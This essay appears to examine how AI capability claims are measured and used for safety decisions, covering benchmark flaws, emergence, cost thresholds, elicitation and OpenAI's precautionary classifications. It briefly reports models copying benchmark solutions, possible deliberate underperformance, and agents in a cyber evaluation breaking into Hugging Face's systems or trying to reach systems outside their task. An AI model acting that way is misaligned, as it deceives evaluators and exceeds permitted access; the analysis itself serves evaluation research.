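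OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Developers benefit when people blame a low score on the test, so outside reviewers should check such audits. The published examples at least let readers see why a correct repair would fail.

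### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Scoring rules can also affect when an ability seems to appear. Researchers had reported that large language models show "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones acquire suddenly and unpredictably. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the scoring.

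The main example is arithmetic. If a model has a chance p of getting each digit right, its chance of getting a whole L-digit answer right is about p^L. This assumes the digits are independent, which is only roughly true. The table shows what happens as p rises steadily.

| Chance of getting each digit right | All 5 digits right | All 10 digits right | Average wrong digits out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
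| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 1 |

The number of wrong digits falls by one in each row, while the success rate for ten-digit answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of success would usually get nothing right in 100 questions, and a researcher might conclude that it can't add. When Schaeffer and his colleagues used more questions, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

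Schaeffer and his colleagues also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. This percentage would be weaker evidence that the rules produce the sudden jumps in scores if researchers had used those rules most often. Stronger evidence is that, for one family of models, the jumps disappeared when the team rescored the same tasks with a measure that gives credit based on the probabilities the model assigned.

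Changing the scoring measure does not always remove a threshold in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, accuracy stayed around 25%, the same as guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then accuracy began to rise. The probability the models gave to the correct answer followed the same pattern. Because accuracy rose gradually after that point, the result is better evidence that the ability starts late than that it appears suddenly.

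A smooth measure can also mislead. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so a lower score is better. On a four-option question, a model that gives 100% to a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives 25% to every option scores 0.75. The second model looks twice as good, but neither model's probabilities help identify the correct option.

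Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) qualified Schaeffer's 2023 argument in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that the probability a model gives to the correct answer usually rises predictably with the computation used in training, but the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the available options is much less predictable. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 1% to 4%, while the combined probability of the wrong answers rises from 1% to 12%. The correct answer's share falls from 50% to 25%, although the model has become four times as likely to produce it. Switching to a continuous measure is therefore not enough to make an ability predictable.

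*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures during training, which scoring cutoffs can't explain. But the measures include word length and vocabulary, so the jumps are better evidence of a change in how a model writes than of a new ability to do a particular task.

The dispute is partly about what counts as having the ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a measure's meaning matters as well as its mathematical form. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit in ten, so an all-or-nothing score suits the bank, and for its purposes the ability really does appear late. Someone forecasting when it will appear should count wrong digits instead. Similarly, if an infant's representation of a hidden toy strengthens steadily until one day she lifts the cloth, a pass/fail search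 test registers the ability only on that day, while a graded measure could help predict it.

### What a checkable claim includes

The claim "Claude Mythos Preview can take over a company's network" is hard to check because two testers could agree on every result and still disagree about the claim. A checkable version would be that the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated network takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, in AISI's test setup, with no active defenders and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that the same takeover would take a person 20 hours.

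This version covers five things that a capability claim should state:

- The harness, including the tools, the memory and the limit on computation. AISI found that models kept making progress as they used more tokens, so a smaller limit would have given a lower result.
- The number of attempts, and whether the figure is an average or the best of them.
- The rule for success, including how it treats partial progress and cheating.
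- The reliability level, which here is three successes in ten.
- The comparison group, including whether the human figure comes from timed experts or, as here, from an estimate.

The number of attempts also limits how precisely a test can measure a success rate. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the later version also completed the industrial network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

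## Capability claims that trigger safety measures

A company that is about to release a model has to choose its safeguards now, even if it is unsure whether the model can take over a network. In choosing, it will treat the capability as either present or absent, whereas a researcher with the same doubt can run more attempts and publish later.

The usual scientific criterion is not designed for deciding whether an AI system needs safeguards. Researchers conventionally accept no more than a 5% chance of reporting an effect when none exists, and often accept a much larger chance of missing a real one. This makes sense in a journal, where an undemonstrated capability remains an open question. But a company that leaves out safeguards because nobody has demonstrated a dangerous capability is acting as if the capability is absent.

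### The cost of each error

Let p be the probability that a model has the capability. A developer who acts as if the capability is present makes a mistake only if it is absent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false attribution. Acting as if it is absent has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false denial. The developer should therefore act as if the capability is present when:

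p > cost of false attribution / (cost of false attribution + cost of false denial)

If the two errors are equally serious, the cut-off is 0.5. If a false denial is nine times as serious, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 models like this one have the capability, which gives a prior probability of 0.3. A test detects the capability in 60% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that lack it. Of the 300 models that have it, 120 fail the test. Of the 700 that lack it, 665 fail. In total, 785 models fail, so the probability that a model that fails has the capability is 120/785, or about 0.15. If the test detected the capability in 90% of the models that have it, only 30 of the 300 would fail, and the probability would be 30/695, or about 0.04.

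| Detection rate | Probability after a failed test | Equal costs (cut-off 0.5) | False denial nine times as costly (cut-off 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15 | Treat as absent | Treat as present |
| 90% | 0.04 | Treat as absent | Treat as absent |

With the weaker test, the probability that the system has the capability is about 0.84 after a pass and 0.15 after a fail. Both are above 0.1, so a developer with that cut-off would add safeguards whatever the result and has no reason to run the test. A fail can change the decision only if the test's detection rate is above about 75%.

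OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company must add safeguards, counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability costs less than that on average, because most models released by mistake would not cause a disaster. Suppose that releasing a model with the capability but without safeguards adds a 1% chance of $200 billion of damage, an expected cost of $2 billion, and that unnecessary safeguards cost $100 million. Safeguards are then justified if the probability that the model has the capability is above about 0.05. If the added chance of damage is only 0.01%, the expected cost is $20 million and the cut-off rises to 0.83. Two people who agree about what a model can do may therefore disagree about safeguards because they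 estimate these numbers differently.

### Elicitation

The detection rate depends partly on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses dangerous requests will fail a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge, and a model without the right tools may fail a task it could otherwise do. Removing such obstacles is called elicitation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes elicitation methods for an agent that could browse the web and run programs, which included different prompts, different software around the model, and extra training to produce a "helpful-only" version. OpenAI still calls the results a lower bound, because more training or longer attempts might have revealed more capability.

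Testers can also count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. Allowing several attempts suits a safety decision because an attacker can keep trying.

Repeating a test helps less if every run has the same fault. Two independent failures on the 60% test would lower the probability from 0.3 to about 0.07. If both failures happened because the model lacked a necessary tool, the second would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 0.15. SecureBio had a similar problem when it tested the ChatGPT agent's knowledge of biology. During part of the testing, the agent stopped carrying out long searches and began to answer after a single short step. It then scored lower than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but those scores are weak evidence of what the working version could do. A model may also underperform deliberately, which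 would lower the detection rate, and more attempts might not correct this.

More effort can also lead to false attributions, because an agent that can browse the web may find the answers to a test. OpenAI treats this as contamination because the score no longer measures the model's own reasoning. But for a safety decision, finding the answer may be part of the capability that matters. Someone trying to make a weapon doesn't care whether the model worked out the instructions or found them in an obscure paper. The score is misleading only if the model found an answer key that would not exist outside the test.

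### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

OpenAI's framework sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 could.

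In July 2025, OpenAI treated the ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High. The test results were mixed. On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, every model tested did better than 80% of experts with PhDs, but none matched the experts' consensus answers. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median expert. Outside experts who used the agent thought that inexperienced people would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that its errors could set even someone with some experience back by months.

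OpenAI argued that earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement since then might look minor, but together they could have taken the agent across it. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although the company couldn't be sure it was dangerous. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

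The decision is reasonable under the cost rule if OpenAI thought the probability was well below one half but above its cut-off. OpenAI published neither its probability estimate nor its cut-off, so outsiders can't check this.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities show how the evidence needed for precaution differs from that needed for a firm claim. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

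OpenAI acted before it had a firmer result. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor all of the model's agentic uses. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections,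 as announced in its *Safety overview* (2026).

The September evidence would support a claim about Astra's ability even for someone who didn't care about safety, but by OpenAI's own account the August evidence would not. Because OpenAI acted as a precaution, its stricter controls began 25 days earlier than if it had waited for the firmer conclusion.

The definition requires "many" well-protected systems without giving a number, so whether two kinds, a browser and an operating system, are enough is still a matter of judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the lower cyber threshold vague and says it is unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. OpenAI could have stated in advance how many systems, and of what kinds, would be enough, even if no threshold can avoid vague terms entirely.

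### What counts as help in a biology laboratory

A threshold such as "meaningful help to novices" concerns people as well as models. Carro and colleagues distinguish tests of what a system can do from impact evaluations, which treat the system's assistance as an intervention and measure its effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published impact evaluation in a biology laboratory.

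The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

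The researchers had decided in advance that their main endpoint would be completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). By this measure, the models gave no detectable help.

Other endpoints suggest that the language models gave some help. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = .059). When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction and a large increase.

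A sceptic and a worried official can both quote this trial accurately, the sceptic using the first result and the official the last. The main endpoint deserves more trust as a scientific finding, because the researchers could not have picked it to suit the data. But it was poorly suited to detecting danger. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, and so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

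If we put that figure into the cost rule, with a prior probability of 0.3 for a doubling and a false alarm rate of 5%, a result that is not statistically significant lowers the probability only to about 0.22. The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because the group with models did slightly worse. It still doesn't justify the headline that AI gives novices no help.

The trial may also have underestimated how much the models could help a determined person. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and users have both changed since.

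The result shows that high scores on biology questions are weak evidence about what a beginner can do in a laboratory. The study also made the work easier in some respects, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even the few who finished had not shown that they could complete such a project on their own. This does not show that OpenAI's decision in July 2025 was wrong, because OpenAI made it while the trial was still running, and a modest effect can matter if the harm is severe enough.

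### Claims about automated AI research

Developers also watch for models that can do AI research, because such models might speed up the development of their successors. Claims about this ability also rest on different endpoints. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

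When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention in over half of cases. OpenAI also reports that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

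In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder, independent test. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups as if they were conference submissions.

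The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it worked on one of the questions in different software.

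| Claim or study | Endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks under human direction | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic's "led" share | Proportion of research and development that Claude leads | 26% |
| Anthropic's pace of progress | A sustained doubling | Not found |
| Kirgis and colleagues | An original, publishable answer to an open question | Two papers, both rejected |

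These results are compatible, because an agent can do all the engineering for a study and still be bad at deciding which study to do. If agents did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the project would take 74% of the original time. The pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, rather than double. In OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Agents would have to eliminate 80% of the development time to reach that pace.

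The rejected papers are limited evidence that agents cannot do original research. The test used only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Both agents also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so software that made them explore for longer might have led to better work. Newer models may also do better.

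The agents' automated reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer might be useful for training better research agents. But as they acknowledge, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To learn whether the reviewer can recognise good research, they would have to test it on papers that deserve acceptance.

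The most useful endpoint for a safety decision depends on the danger. Pace is the most direct measure of whether AI development is becoming too fast to oversee, but it shows the change only after it has happened. Success on individual tasks gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. OpenAI's framework uses both indicators for its Critical level, which is sensible when a late warning could lead to serious harm.

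### What an unplanned success proves

Sometimes a capability appears outside any test designed to find it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents in a cyber evaluation had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident proves that the agents could do this in those conditions, so there is no need to ask whether an awkward answer format hid the ability or whether a simulated network was realistic enough.

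A single success doesn't establish how often the agents would succeed. It could come from ten runs or ten thousand, and people hear about successes much more often than about uneventful runs. It also doesn't show that the agents would succeed against a better-protected target.

Estimating how often a model behaves this way requires recreating the situation many times, so OpenAI built a test based on the incident, using the hardest tasks from the original evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach systems outside its task in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. These figures measure how often the models attempted something forbidden, whether or not they would have succeeded, in a situation that OpenAI chose because it was likely to provoke the behaviour. Astra's true rate may also be above zero. If OpenAI had run 100 tests, for example, zero attempts would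 still be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

### Rushing on overattribution

Some critics think safety testers make the opposite mistake and see dangerous minds in systems that have only learned to imitate people. People readily attribute understanding to machines, as users did in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) examines a rule that he attributes to several of these critics. Under this rule, behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. For a language model, that reason might be symbol grounding, which means that its words are connected to the things they refer to.

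Rushing shows that the rule has a strange consequence when we express it in probabilities. Under the rule, learning only that a system passed a test doesn't change the probability that it has the ability. But the critics also think that a pass raises this probability once we know whether the system has the theoretical feature, and that among systems that pass, those with the feature are more likely to have the ability. The table gives an invented example that meets all these conditions.

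| Test result | Chance of the ability with the feature | Chance of the ability without it | Share of systems with the feature | Overall chance of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90% | 30% | 33% | 50% |
| Fail | 70% | 10% | 67% | 50% |

Passing the test raises the chance that a system has the ability by 20 percentage points, whether or not the system has symbol grounding. The overall chance can stay at 50% only if symbol grounding is rarer among the systems that pass. A system that fails to answer our questions would then be more likely to have symbol grounding than one that answers them, which is absurd.

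The critics could weaken their claim and say that behaviour is only very weak evidence. Rushing replies with a dilemma. Suppose a pass raises the probability of an ability by a tiny amount. The gap between the ability's probability after a pass and after a failure is that amount divided by the chance of failing. If the rise is 1 percentage point and the chance of failing is 90%, the gap is only 1.1 points, and in most cases the same absurd result follows. The gap can be large only if failure is very unlikely. For a 1-point rise to give a 50-point gap, the chance of failing would have to be 2%, so we would have to expect almost every system to pass.

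Rushing's argument defeats the strict rule, but the second half of the dilemma is less damaging than he suggests. Language models, unlike most things, can reasonably be expected to write coherent poems, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. A critic can say that a pass is weak evidence because models without the ability often pass too. In the earlier example, if models without the capability passed 50% of the time instead of 5%, a pass would raise the probability only from 0.30 to 0.34. Rushing recommends something similar. He thinks evaluators should ask how likely the behaviour is under each plausible account of its cause, and revise those accounts when a system does something unexpected.

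The strict rule is also a poor guide for safety because, like Morgan's Canon, it guards only against attributing a capacity that isn't there. Rushing acknowledges that this error does harm. Testers who flag a harmless model may delay a useful tool or draw attention away from harms that are already happening. But many safety thresholds don't mention understanding. If a model can find and exploit flaws in a bank's computers, the bank needs protection whether or not the model's words are grounded. The critics' doubts matter more when evaluators want to predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested.

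### The case against precaution

The strongest practical argument against precaution is that false attribution can do more harm than supporters of precaution assume. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work that defends computer systems against attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people who use Astra in ChatGPT may have to review a flagged action, while a task sent to the model by another company's software will stop. If defenders lose a tool that would have helped them repair flaws, the safeguards leave some systems open to attack. Counting this among the harms of false attribution raises the cut-off.

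Restrictions on one model can also achieve less than they seem to. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. This suggests that the restrictions reduced OpenAI's overall research only slightly, which supports taking precautions. But it also means that most of the work moved to other models instead of slowing down, so the restrictions did not address concerns about those models.

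Another objection is that precautionary classifications may be impossible to disprove. If every test result is only a lower bound, a failed test never shows that a capability is absent, and a developer can always say it cannot rule the capability out. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI again classified a model as High in biology without definitive evidence, in almost the same words it had used for the ChatGPT agent. This reasoning has the same weakness as that of a psychologist who explains away an infant's every failure to search, because no result would count against the claim.

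OpenAI's tests can evidently lead to a lower classification, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI judged the ChatGPT agent to be below the High level in cybersecurity while treating it as High in biology, and it placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical. It is harder to say what result would have led to a lower classification in biology.

A developer could answer the objection by naming that result in advance. For the biology threshold, it might come from a larger trial. If about 7% of people succeed without a language model, the trial would need roughly 450 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finding no significant effect would then lower a prior probability of 0.3 to about 0.04, as in the example with the better test. But Hong and colleagues finished their much smaller trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. If a developer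 waited that long for an answer, newer models would already have replaced the ones tested.
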